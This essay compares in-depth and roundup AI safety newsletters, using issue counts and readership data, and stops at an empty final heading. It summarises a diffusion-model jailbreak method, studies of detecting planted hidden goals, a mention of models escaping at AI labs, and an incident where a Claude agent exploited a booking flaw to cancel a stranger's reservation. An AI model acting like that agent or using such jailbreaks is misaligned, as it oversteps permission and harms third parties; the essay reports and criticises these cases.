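# Depth versus breadth in AI safety newsletters

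## The two formats, as seen in the ML Safety Newsletter

An AI safety newsletter is a periodical, usually free and usually sent by email, that reports on work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some newsletters follow research papers, others follow companies, laws and accidents, and a few try to follow everything. More appears than any subscriber can read, so the editor has to decide how to use a limited number of words. In the depth format, the editor explains a few papers well enough that many readers don't need to open them. In the breadth format, or roundup, the editor covers many items, most with a link and a few lines.

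The Guardrail (2026), a weekly digest of new AI safety papers, gives an idea of how much a newsletter has to leave out. According to its archive, it picked 10 of 664 papers in the week of 19 to 25 January 2026 and 10 of 2,591 in the week of 11 to 17 May. Over the eleven weeks from 12 January to 29 March, there were 9,716 papers for 110 places. These numbers count every paper the digest screened, so they probably include many that are only loosely related to safety, and the May figure could reflect a wider search as much as more research. But even if only one paper in ten was relevant, there were about 260 relevant papers in that week in May.

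It is hard to check how the digest gets from 2,591 to 10. Each of the top five papers has marks out of ten for significance, novelty and quality, plus an overall score. In the May issue, the first paper has 10, 9 and 8 and the next four have 9, 9 and 8, yet all five have an overall score of 9.0. Readers can't tell from the issue who assigns the marks, or whether a person does. The write-ups are also short, at around 60 words for each of the top five and one sentence for each of the rest. The first write-up describes an attack on a "PRNG" without explaining that this means a pseudorandom number generator. A specialist can decide from this whether to open the paper, but most other people will learn little more than that somebody has found a new attack on image generators.

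### Both formats in one issue

The ML Safety Newsletter's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, from 2021, is a small example of the two formats side by side. Dan Hendrycks, the machine learning (ML) researcher who founded the newsletter, had earlier contributed to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter and now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. Several of the papers in the roundup were submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main annual meetings.

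Three papers get summaries of about 95, 80 and 77 words. The second covers TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often language models repeat common human misconceptions. In five sentences, Hendrycks reports that larger models repeat misconceptions more often, gives one figure (a model with 6 billion parameters did 17% worse than one with 0.125 billion) and concludes that simply training more capable models may make the problem worse. The summary fits a lot into about 80 words, but it leaves out what the questions look like and how TruthfulQA determines whether an answer is true. A reader would need both to dispute the result.

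Around the summaries are twelve links, each with a description of between 5 and 14 words. Hendrycks sorted them under four headings:

- robustness, or how well models hold up against unusual or hostile inputs (four links)
- monitoring, or detecting when something is wrong with a model or its inputs (four)
- alignment, or getting models to pursue the goals that people intend (two)
- external safety, which takes in the hazards around a model, such as insecure code and poor institutional decisions (two)

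One entry under robustness reads, in full, "Certifying robustness to adversarial patches." Someone who works on certified defenses knows from those five words what the paper is about and probably whether to read it, while someone who works on reinforcement learning finds out only that the topic exists. The headings help a little by showing newcomers which problem the unfamiliar words relate to.

The fifteen entries, including summaries and links, total about 360 words. Issue 18 of the ML Safety Newsletter, from early 2026, has nearly that many on a single paper. It contains three items and no link lists. Excluding captions, the items are about 320, 340 and 585 words long, on average five times as long as the 2021 summaries.

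Some of the extra length is background that the first issue left out. In 2021 Hendrycks wrote of "ResNets" and a "vector-quantized encoder" without explaining either. The opening item of issue 18 is about using diffusion language models to generate jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It first explains that a diffusion language model learns to restore words deleted from a passage, whereas an ordinary language model predicts one next word after another. This makes the attack easy to follow, because a model that fills gaps can fill in the request that would have come before a given harmful answer. The item then reports a 53% success rate against GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. The 585-word item, on how narrow training can affect unrelated behavior, covers several experiments from one paper.

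### What a long item contains

The item on Activation Oracles, the second of the three, is the most regular example of the depth format. It opens with a one-line takeaway that a new method for scanning a language model's internal representations can detect hidden goals and knowledge that other methods miss. At 20 words, the takeaway is not much longer than the longest link of 2021, and a roundup could have ended the item there.

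The item then describes an earlier method, LatentQA, which researchers at UC Berkeley developed in late 2024. LatentQA uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it processes text, to answer plain questions about the model, such as what its goal is. However, it was trained only to recover information from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If those instructions tell a model to act like a pirate, anyone with access to the prompt can read that goal. The worrying goals are those that a model picks up in training and that appear in no prompt, and LatentQA had not been trained to find them.

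A team led by Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI kept LatentQA's architecture but used larger and more varied training data. The oracles also learned to find information that doesn't appear in the model's input text. In one test, the researchers trained a model to hint at the secret word "tree" without ever revealing it, and the oracle recovered the word from the activations alone. In another, they trained a model to give manipulative and harmful advice in some cases, and the oracle detected that tendency without seeing any of the model's conversation.

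The newsletter then describes a comparison between the oracles and rival methods, including LatentQA and the leading techniques that work with or without access to a model's internals. The tasks include extracting hidden words, hidden instructions and gender biases. The oracles perform "competitively" on these tasks, and the results hold across models of different sizes and from different companies.

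Every item in the issue ends with a section headed "Why This Matters". According to this one, auditors could identify hidden goals that a model developed in training. The next sentence adds the caveat that the researchers had tested the method only on fairly small models, and only on secrets and harmful habits they had planted themselves. It therefore remains open whether the method would work on a frontier model with a goal that nobody planted.

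According to the item's opening takeaway, the oracles detect what other methods miss, but in the comparison that follows they roughly match the best of those methods. A subscriber who read only the takeaway would believe something stronger than the reported results support, and could not tell this from the takeaway alone. This discrepancy is the strongest argument in the issue for longer items.

The item also has gaps. Its prose gives no numbers, so readers have to get the size of any advantage from the chart or the paper, and it does not explain how the activations get into the oracle. The newsletter is enough for understanding the idea, but not for building on the method.

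### When the link lists went

The ML Safety Newsletter changed formats gradually. Issue 2 had nine one-line links, and issues 3 and 4 had 22 each. Issue 7 had only four, alongside eight summaries, several of them much longer than those of 2021. Issues 8 and 10 each had seven links, and issue 10 also had eight summaries. Issue 16, from 2025, had three long items, each with a takeaway and a "Why This Matters", and no lists of other papers, so the newsletter dropped the lists somewhere between issues 10 and 16. Coverage fell from 28 pieces of work in issue 3, most of them described in one line, to three in issue 18.

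Part of the explanation may be that the links could be posted elsewhere. In issue 4, Hendrycks announced a subreddit, a Reddit forum, for safety papers that the newsletter left out, with additions several times a week. Issue 8 referred readers there for the latest papers. But issue 4 still had 22 links, so the subreddit did not replace them at once. The closing paragraph of issue 18, which lists other CAIS projects, does not mention the subreddit.

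The stated audience hardly changed. Hendrycks described the first issue as part of a community-building effort, and meant it to report experimental safety work in a form that machine learning researchers in general would find "palatable". *MLSN #9* replaced "palatable" with "accessible". Either format can serve that aim. A long list of conference papers shows a skeptical ML researcher that safety is a normal, active technical field. An explanation lets the same researcher follow work outside their specialty, which a list of titles does not.

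### A second newsletter

Issue 9 also announced that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had just started the AI Safety Newsletter, which would come out more often, go beyond technical papers and address a broader audience. CAIS's *AISN #28* reviewed 2023, and its *AISN #45* (2024) reviewed the following year. CAIS published twelve issues between 17 June and 24 November 2026, about one a fortnight, ending with issue 86.

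The ML Safety Newsletter, by contrast, comes out less often than planned. Hendrycks intended it to be monthly, but the introduction to the second issue, *[MLSN #2]: Adversarial Training*, by Dan H (2021), no longer used the word (Dan H is his name on the forum LessWrong). In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed 18 issues and described the schedule as infrequent. No issue 19 seems to have followed by early December. Since issue 9 of the technical newsletter, then, CAIS has published nine more issues of it and 86 of the general one.

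The two formats differ more in subject than in depth. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cover Anthropic's stock market launch, lawsuits against AI companies and Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia. The audio edition runs fifteen and a half minutes, which leaves several minutes for each story. Hiscott and Hendrycks promise that readers need no technical background. The Center for AI Safety recommends the ML Safety Newsletter for "highly technical safety news."

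The two formats overlap somewhat. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts a benchmark of how often models cheat next to news of the Trump–Xi summit, and an earlier issue, the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Superintelligence Strategy*, paired a policy paper with a technical one on measuring honesty. Hendrycks co-wrote that policy paper, and CAIS led the public statement about Anthropic that issue 86 reports. Issue 2 of the technical newsletter likewise summarizes a paper by Hendrycks's own group, in the first person ("we"). When an issue has few items, each decision to cover in-house work takes up a larger share of what subscribers see.

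The ML Safety Newsletter did not cover the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, the internal models that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, or the midterm elections in November. The AI Safety Newsletter covered all three. Its readers might well have heard that models cheat on tests, but they would be unlikely to learn how an Activation Oracle differs from LatentQA or why a model that fills in blanks is good at writing jailbreaks. Neither newsletter now carries the old link lists, so a subscriber who wants a five-word notice of a new paper on adversarial patches has to go to the subreddit or to a digest like The Guardrail.

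## The Alignment Newsletter: from reading list to explanations

The Alignment Newsletter went from many links to a few explanations some years before the ML Safety Newsletter did, and its editor, Rohin Shah, published his reasons and readership figures as he went. Shah started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. As he recounts in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already did this for himself, so he volunteered to do it for everybody. To save his colleagues more time, he briefly summarized each paper and said when it was worth reading. By the fourth internal issue he had more links than he could summarize, so he began sending some without comment. The first public issue followed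 on 9 April 2018.

An issue from that April has 21 entries. Eight have summaries, nine are bare titles, three refer to another newsletter (Import AI) and one is a news item. Issue 149, from spring 2021, has six entries, and Shah summarized all of them. In the archive of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the titles of the first 53 issues contain only a number and sometimes a date, while most later titles name an idea, such as "The attainable utility theory of impact".

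### Advertisements and explanations

Shah didn't plan this change, and in 2019 he wrote that he didn't know exactly why his summaries had grown. By 2021 he called the two kinds he wrote advertisements and explanations. An advertisement gives a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to open it. An explanation also gives the key insight that made the results possible, with examples and explanations of jargon, so that readers can learn the insight without reading the paper. He believed he had moved towards explanations over time.

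He didn't label individual summaries, but it is easy to find one of each. The April 2018 issue has a 51-word summary of "Two guarantees", a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to the summary, the minimum goal of alignment research would be an AI with good average-case behavior and reasonable worst-case behavior. It then mentions "some discussion" of how to establish the two guarantees for amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a capable system out of weaker ones that each handle part of a task. Readers have to go to the post for the argument itself, but the summary is a good advertisement because anyone who works on amplification will know to click.

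Issue 149 has about 340 words on a paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Shah starts with a robot that passes a person on the right. If its path can only be changed a little at a time, the robot can't be made to pass on the left, because some path in between goes straight into the person. Fine-tuning, or training an agent further on a new task, changes the network's parameters a little at a time, which probably changes its behavior gradually too. So fine-tuning should fail when every route from the old behavior to the new one passes through a disaster. Cao, Kwon and colleagues recommend training first in a simulation without the penalty for crashing, then gradually bringing the penalty back.

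The reader could now explain the idea to someone else. Shah says the method was significantly faster than others in several robotics experiments, but he doesn't say by how much. He then questions the main assumption, an objection that would mean little to someone who knew only the paper's results. A large network might evaluate both left and right and then pick one, in which case a tiny change to its parameters could flip the choice and there would be no gap to cross.

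### Opinions, highlights and the spreadsheet

Shah put the objection under a separate heading, "Rohin's opinion". His rule in 2021 was that a summary contains claims the paper's authors would agree with, while an opinion contains claims he believed, whether or not the authors agreed. He often let authors comment on both before publication, and they usually had only small corrections.

Shah thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they consider important, so they tend to oversell them, and a researcher who didn't do the work can help readers judge how much the results matter. Shah noticed that he couldn't play this role for his own work. In issue 149 he summarized a paper he had co-written, said so, and added no opinion.

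Summary and opinion were less separate than they looked, because Shah usually left claims he thought were wrong out of a summary unless they were central to the article. This spared readers some errors but also hid them, so a paper with several bad side claims could seem more careful than it was.

Two other features let readers choose how much to read. The highlights section, at the top of each issue, held the items that Shah thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read, which were not necessarily the most important ones. For example, an important paper of practical tips for training systems on human feedback could be left out because many researchers don't work with such systems. In her blog post *Ai Newsletters* (2018), Shah's CHAI colleague Rosie Campbell recommended the section to people short on time, and Shah later gave the same advice.

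The other feature was a spreadsheet of everything the newsletter had included, plus a few more papers. Shah argued that people should think of him as the spreadsheet's maintainer and of the weekly email as a log of changes to it. Readers who came across a new paper could search for its title and read his summary before deciding whether to open it, and those writing a literature review could go through a whole category. He used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week.

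As the summaries grew longer and fewer, the spreadsheet could in principle preserve the breadth that the email was losing, and in 2019 Shah planned to keep adding links to papers he had no time to summarize. But it held little from before 2018, and he often skipped good work in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealized agents) because he found it hard to understand. A database also mainly helps people who already know what to look for, since subscribers won't search for a subfield they have never heard of.

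### What an issue cost

In 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours. Shah spent about 15 of those, and two contributors, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, spent the rest. At first Shah would have read and summarized most of the papers anyway, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. As he lost the urge to read so much, the extra time rose to eight to ten hours. Over the first year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, including 300 to 400 that he would otherwise have spent on something else. That was comparable to the time he had spent on two research projects combined, including the papers and talks.

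Shah spent very little of this time choosing what to include. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that he could decide whether to include an item in about five minutes, and that reading and summarizing took the time. At that rate, he could screen 180 items in 15 hours. A plain list of good papers would therefore be quick to produce, and nearly all the time spent on the newsletter went into the writing that set it apart from a list.

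During the summer of 2019, when the newsletter came out only every two weeks, Shah called for contributors to share the work. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) lists eight active summarizers that September, all of whom could choose to be paid, and a new publisher, Georg Arndt. The newsletter became weekly again. By April 2021, however, more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah thought the program had succeeded but was no longer needed, because the newsletter now covered less and had become more about his own views.

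### More readers, no more clicks

Shah reported his mailing statistics in April 2019 and again in April 2021. The numbers of people below follow from his percentages.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People opening an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People clicking a link | 89–133 | about 98 |
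| Clickers as a share of openers | 20–30% | about 10% |

The number of people who opened an issue roughly doubled, while the number who followed a link stayed about the same. This would be a bad result for a reading list, which is meant to get people to read the papers, but it could be a good one for a newsletter of explanations.

Shah suggested several causes. His fuller summaries may have given people less reason to open the original. He summarized fewer items, so each issue had fewer chances to catch someone's interest. Some subscribers had probably lost interest and now ignored the email, or opened it and closed it at once. He had also done nothing to publicize the newsletter, and he guessed that new subscribers open more emails.

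It's unclear from the figures how much each cause contributed, because the summaries, the number of items and the readership all changed over the same two years, and each change would lower clicks. Subscribers who stopped opening the email can't account for the whole drop, since clicks also fell among people who did open it. But by 2021 those people may have included more skimmers. Clicks per link would show whether having fewer items mattered, and tracking the 2019 subscribers over time would show how many had stopped reading. Shah noted in 2019 that he could study individual subscribers but didn't care enough to do it. The measurements are also noisy. Early in the pandemic, open rates jumped between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah didn't know why. The figures exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

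It isn't clear who the subscribers were, either. Shah estimated in 2019 that even if most safety and policy researchers had signed up, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. They included six researchers with no public interest in existential risk, three students, and two people who worked with AI startups. He couldn't find another five. He had been writing for technical safety researchers and was surprised that others found the newsletter useful. He listed the hypothesis that the summaries gave people an illusion of understanding, but didn't find it plausible. Click rates can't rule it out, because readers will skip the link whether they understood the explanation or only think they did.

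### What readers said they wanted

Shah also asked readers directly what they thought. Some answered in comments under the 2019 retrospective, and a small survey in 2021 drew 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, which is under 3% of the number of subscribers. People working in the field were quite a bit more likely to answer the survey than the typical reader. On a scale from 1 ("Useless") to 5 ("This is amazing!"), the average ratings were:

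- the newsletter overall: 4.47
- regular summaries: 4.27
- highlights: 4.02
- opinions: 3.95
- as a source of interesting things to read: 3.91
- issues devoted to a single topic: 3.88

In hindsight, it made sense to Shah that the newsletter as a whole had scored higher than its parts, because a person may subscribe for one part and ignore the rest. The last result, for single-topic issues such as the one on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of AI timelines, surprised him because they were the extreme form of an explanation and readers had told him unprompted that they especially liked them. He decided to write somewhat fewer of them. With so few responses, the gaps between the bottom four scores could easily be due to chance, but the regular summaries' lead over the single-topic issues is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that these readers preferred explanations of several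 things each week to a long explanation of one thing. Perhaps this is because a single-topic issue has nothing for a subscriber who doesn't care about the topic.

When asked what they got from the newsletter, readers most often said it helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that didn't appear on the Alignment Forum. That is a reason to want breadth, which Shah, the editor, had been cutting for two years. One or two readers asked for links to interesting papers he had no time to summarize. Shah replied that he used to include these but stopped because nobody seemed to click on them.

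Clicks are a poor measure of the value of such links, though. A researcher who reads the title of a paper on adversarial examples without clicking still learns that the paper exists, and may remember it months later when it becomes relevant. This would count as no interest in Shah's statistics. He may have been right that few people valued the bare links, but the lack of clicks doesn't establish it.

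### One person's view of the field

In 2019 Shah worried that there would soon be too much research to summarize. Two years later there was more research, but his summaries were longer because he had become choosier. His views on alignment had settled soon after the first year, and he now picked articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of the problem. He said other researchers would pick quite a different set, and warned readers not to treat his selection as an evaluation of anyone's work. He also said the newsletter was a weaker overview of the field than it used to be, though he thought it was still pretty good.

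He still tried to cover almost every high-quality paper directly about alignment. Most of the lost coverage was in neighboring areas, where he relied on quick guesses about which papers would be exciting. He also required articles to offer something conceptually new, so he would usually have left out a replication of a known result, and subscribers could read about a striking finding without ever learning whether it held up.

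Shah worried most that the newsletter might cause an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people take one another's agreement as independent evidence. He thought nearly everyone in the field read it, so if he wrote something wrong, many researchers might believe it and then become more confident when they found that others did too.

On balance he wasn't very worried. Each issue had so much in it that a single idea was unlikely to stick with everyone, so only big ideas that he repeated often could cascade. His best example of such an idea was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a whole paradigm just because their colleagues had.

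A commenter on LessWrong rated the risk as very low, mainly because the newsletter kept Shah's opinions visibly separate from the papers' claims, and added that people in this field are unusually alert to cascades. Shah agreed that the separation helped but wasn't confident that it was enough. He pointed out that people often agree uncritically with journalists, and that researchers reading about someone else's specialty are in a similar position. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for alignment research that might have strong amplification effects. Shah agreed that this was true among safety researchers.

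His first reason for not worrying became weaker as the newsletter changed. By 2021 it had fewer items competing for attention, and he had chosen them to fit a more settled framework, which makes it more likely that the same big ideas kept coming up. As a remedy, the LessWrong commenter had proposed having two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, but most contributors had since gone and hardly anyone was left to do it.

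The risk of cascades was also one of Shah's reasons for avoiding strong criticism in public. He wanted to leave room for views he disagreed with and avoid attacking weak versions of them. He also didn't want to alienate people. And when he disliked a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to its authors. His harsher comments went into a private edition for CHAI, and the script that built the newsletter from the spreadsheet removed them from the public one.

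Shah conceded that holding back made it more likely that he would give a false impression. Disagreement also helps research, but he thought it could happen in forum threads and conversations instead. That works for people who take part in them, but a student who knew the field only through the newsletter saw mild or favorable opinions and couldn't tell which of them had a harsher version inside CHAI. The policy may also have reduced feedback. Shah received a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks, and one reader said he felt less urgency to correct anything without strong negative opinions.

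### The end of the newsletter, and a current equivalent

The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, but by then it had nearly stopped. Shah, who had moved to DeepMind, opened issue 172 by apologizing for a long break. He explained that he had been busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to continue, though not every week. Issue 173, on language models from DeepMind, seems to have been the last. Its audio edition, dated 21 July 2022, was still the latest episode in the newsletter's podcast feed in April 2026.

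AI Safety at the Frontier, which Johannes Gasteiger publishes roughly once a month, is a current newsletter in the depth format. Reletter lists its tagline as "Best of AI safety research on frontier models. Obviously, subjective." In *Paper Highlights November 24* (2024), Gasteiger explained that he covered only papers and left out LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts, so that people who mainly follow the forums would hear about outside research. By *Paper Highlights February 25* (2025), he described his focus as machine learning research and frontier models.

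*Paper Highlights of May and June*, a combined issue from 2026, opens with one-line results and then covers about eleven works. The "paper of the month", an Anthropic study of the "Jacobian lens", gets more than 500 words. The lens is a method for reading which concepts a language model represents internally before it answers. In Gasteiger's example, the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers 8, but when researchers replace its internal representation of "spider" with "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps changed between 54% and 70% of the answers. He also reports the researchers' concession that the lens might not show misbehavior that a model has practiced until it is automatic.

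Gasteiger gives the insight, the evidence and the main weakness, which meets most of Shah's definition of an explanation. But the result is harder to follow than Shah's robot example, because Gasteiger uses terms like "residual stream" without explaining them. A reader from outside machine learning would understand little beyond the spider example.

Gasteiger also doesn't separate his opinions from his summaries. The last paragraph on each topic usually mixes the study's limitations with his own verdict, for example that a tool has earned "a place in pre-deployment audits". Gasteiger (2025) gives his job as Alignment Science at Anthropic, and at least four of the eleven works, including the paper of the month, come wholly or partly from Anthropic. The company publishes a great deal of safety research, so this needn't mean favoritism. But readers have to work out which parts are his opinion,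 whereas Shah's readers could skip the opinion and read only the summary.

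## Roundups: Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly posts and Last Week in AI

Like Gasteiger, Zvi Mowshowitz mixes summary with opinion, but he covers nearly all AI news and writes far more. He publishes a numbered AI roundup every Thursday on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, along with several other posts in most weeks. Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast interview *Pick Your Poison* introduced him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle."

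### Inside a weekly post

*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sorts the news of early November into 30 sections, from everyday uses of language models through hacking, jobs, company finances, regulation and computer chips to jokes. Nineteen of the 30 headings returned three weeks later in *AI #196* (2026), and at least 19 of the 24 headings in January's *AI #151* were still in use in November.

A regular reader can therefore go straight to regulation or job losses. Newcomers have a harder time because many headings are jokes or allusions. "A Young Lady's Illustrated Primer" is about education, and "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" is now mostly about ways to detect AI-written text. Mowshowitz said in August that he had started that section expecting AI to flood the world with fakes and make the truth harder to find, but that so far the opposite had happened.

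Only two of the 30 headings in issue 193 mention alignment, the 27th and the 29th. Issue 196 also has two, out of 31. But alignment comes up under other headings too. In *AI #181*, in August, Mowshowitz wrote about a man in Australia who asked an AI agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation. It canceled the booking of the person at the top of the waitlist and moved its user up.

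Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Curran, who passed on the story and argued that the model was aligned with its user because it did what he told it to. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He argues that if he asked for a paperclip and the AI murdered his neighbor to get one, it would have done something he obviously didn't want, even though he got his paperclip. He thinks Claude should have told the user that the only way up the list was to cancel someone else's booking, and assumed that the user had no permission to do that.

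This argument about what alignment means appears in the cybersecurity section, so someone who read only the two alignment sections would miss it. A link alone would have conveyed the incident but not the dispute.

The first five sections of issue 181 contain about 25 items. Some are a single sentence, such as the news that ChatGPT's desktop app had come to some versions of Linux, and others run to several paragraphs. A few sections in the series are just lists. "Get Involved" in issue 151, for example, has six entries on jobs, fellowships and grants in AI safety and policy, four of them with deadlines. Applicants need little more than the link and the date.

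### The reading aids

Each issue has a linked table of contents, usually with a few words after each heading. In issue 193 the table is about 290 words long, so it takes a little over a minute to read and works as a small roundup of its own. Some entries contain news, for example that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was able to compromise the Firefox browser, but others contain almost none, such as "Materials science" for the benchmarks section and "Betrayal" for the jokes.

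Mowshowitz also uses formatting to tell people what to read. He reminded readers in *AI #156 Part 2* that bold marks his top picks and italics mark sections that are "highly skippable". In issue 181, he said he included skippable sections because people had made statements that he had to answer, even though his readers didn't have to follow the exchange.

Of the 30 headings in issue 193, two are in bold, one is in italics, and 27 are unmarked. The bold sections cover a theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and Anthropic's warning that AI might soon speed up its own research. Neither alignment section is in bold, although "Cooperative Alignment" is one of six bold headings in issue 196. Shah chose his highlights for technical alignment researchers, while Mowshowitz chooses his for everyone who follows AI. A researcher who reads only the bold sections may therefore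 learn about the Binance theft and miss an item on how OpenAI monitors its models.

### Posts of their own

Mowshowitz covers the largest subjects in separate posts. *AI #194* (2026) has only short sections, titled "Briefly on...", for three subjects that had their own posts, which were the release of Claude Fable 5.2, news about Nvidia's chief executive, and a report by the evaluator METR on how fast AI research is accelerating. "Quickly, There's No Time", a regular heading for news about how soon powerful AI may arrive, became a post of the same name (2026) when several forecasters changed their predictions in November. In *AI #183*, from August, he described a "new direction of more focused posts" and said he would polish these posts a bit more.

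His blog therefore has both formats. The weekly post covers many subjects and refers readers elsewhere for the ones that need more length. In *AI #185*, from September, he wrote that he didn't have enough days for all the posts he needed to publish, even with Saturdays and Sundays as spare slots.

It also causes delays. Issue 156 came out in two parts, and he still had to put off two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and two other subjects. In *AI #197*, on 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) announced a post for the next day on whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AIs take charge. That post, *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), appeared as planned. But in the same issue he postponed his coverage of a CAIS paper to the following week. He described the paper as proposing to "neutralize" AIs so that nobody has grounds to claim they deserve rights, and called the approach "extremely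 terrible and mistaken". Shah always gave readers the summary before the opinion, but here Mowshowitz's readers got a strong opinion first and had to wait, or find the paper, to learn what CAIS had argued.

Mowshowitz's weekly posts are long, but he deliberately leaves some topics out, so readers can't assume that nothing happened on a subject he doesn't mention. He has said that he skips some topics because he has no time to look into them, and avoids others because his views on them would make it harder to discuss anything else productively. He would also like to write more about games but finds that doing so drives readers away permanently.

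### What it costs to read

In *Who I Follow*, a spring 2026 guide to AI commentators, a newsletter writer who spends several hours a day keeping up with AI counted 11 posts by Mowshowitz in the first half of April, totaling about 97,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, they take about 6.7 hours to read, or 27 minutes a day over the 15 days, without opening any links. The three items in issue 18 of the ML Safety Newsletter take about five minutes, so 78 issues of that length would match Mowshowitz's output for the period.

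This is one person's count for one fortnight, and it includes everything on the blog. Mowshowitz's output also varies. In May he wrote in *AI #170* that, after many months of posting five times a week, he was using a relative lull in the news to rest. The roundups are long even in a lull. The table gives word counts for three of them, estimated at six characters a word.

| Issue | Sections | Words | Minutes to read | Position of the alignment headings |
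|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 (January) | 24 | 9,300 | 39 | 23rd |
| 170 (May) | 33 | 14,200 | 59 | 29th |
| 181 (August) | 28 | 15,100 | 63 | 26th and 27th |

*Who I Follow* ranks Mowshowitz first among 38 sources and recommends him to anyone who could follow only one, citing his comprehensive coverage and consistently solid insight. The writer reads all of it but advises everybody else to skim for the most interesting parts. Skimming takes much less time, since an average section of issue 181 is about 540 words, and the table of contents and three such sections take about eight minutes to read. The guide ranks Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI third and praises Clark for picking a few papers or topics each week and going deep on them, so at least one heavy reader wants both formats.

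### Why he doesn't write shorter

In November 2025 Mowshowitz discussed a suggestion by the writer Visakan Veerasamy that blog posts could get much longer now that fewer people read them. Mowshowitz guessed that posts would become either very short or very long. In his view, a writer who wants a short piece should cut it as far as possible, and one who is writing a long piece anyway should include everything.

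Mowshowitz also finds short pieces harder to write than long ones. He struggles over each word of a 500-to-800-word piece, which takes him much more work per word and often more work in total. The journalist Timothy Lee holds the opposite, that a good 2,000-word piece takes a lot more than four times the work of a good 500-word one.

They may both be right, because they write different things. The parts of a long article have to fit together, and its author may have cut it down from a much longer draft. The 28 sections of issue 181 hardly depend on one another, so Mowshowitz can add a section without revising the rest. His experience is good evidence of how much work a roundup takes, but not of how much a long explanation takes. Shah's figures don't contradict it either, because he spent most of his 15 hours a week reading and summarizing papers and didn't record how much of that time went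 into keeping the summaries short.

Leaving a post uncut saves the writer time, but readers may have to spend that time instead. Suppose Mowshowitz would need three hours to cut 2,000 words from a post. If a thousand people read those words, they spend about 140 hours in total. The case for leaving the words in depends on most people skipping them, or on the words being worth the time.

Mowshowitz says some passages have to be in a post even though he knows most readers will skip them. He also says a reference post can be useful even if nobody clicks on it, because it shows that the writer has done the work. He can then state his conclusion briefly elsewhere. His old posts also serve him as an archive, as Shah's spreadsheet did for Shah, and he has a custom chatbot that searches them.

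### The second-hand audience

Mowshowitz's other reason for not worrying about length is that he thinks most people who encounter an idea from a successful post never read the post and hear about it from someone who did. He took this view from Alex Danco by way of Patrick McKenzie, both of whom write about technology and business.

Mowshowitz has a rough model of how this happens, with four levels of people. People at level 1 can come up with new ideas. People at level 2 can understand those ideas, combine them and explain them to level 3. People at level 3 explain them to the general public, who are level 4 and pass a simplified and garbled version to one another. Someone can be at level 1 in one subject and lower in others. A level 1 thinker can write a simpler version for a broad audience, but Mowshowitz thinks it is very hard for the same text to also convey the full concept to other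 level 1 thinkers.

On this account, it matters little that most people will never read 15,000 words, as long as the right people do and repeat the important parts. Mowshowitz says his own posts almost never go viral, and that his ideas spread when somebody quotes or repackages them. This is plausible, but he relies on his impressions and offers no figures on who repeats what. If the people who pass on his ideas also skim his long posts, they may repeat a conclusion without having seen the qualifications, and the garbling would start with them, earlier than he supposes.

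### Does bundling help alignment news?

By Mowshowitz's rough measure of what his readers open, his top posts never do twice as well as a typical one, and his least popular, those only about AI alignment or policy, do at most 30% worse. This might suggest that alignment news belongs in the weekly roundup, which has a bigger audience.

The figure doesn't show that, because it measures views, and someone who opens the roundup may not reach its 26th section. If 1,000 people open a typical post, at least 700 should open one about alignment. An item in the roundup reaches more people only if over 70% of those who open the roundup get to it. In issue 181, someone reading straight through at 240 words a minute would reach the first alignment section after about 55 minutes. Many people will skip ahead from the table of contents, but they are probably the people who would have opened a separate post.

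Some of the 700 won't finish the separate post either, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a loss of at most 30% seems worth accepting for a subject big enough to fill a post, and Mowshowitz's habit of splitting off big subjects fits his own numbers. Bundling makes more sense for short items that couldn't stand alone. It may also reach a few people who would never open a post about alignment but come across the gym story while looking for news about hackers, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

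### Last Week in AI

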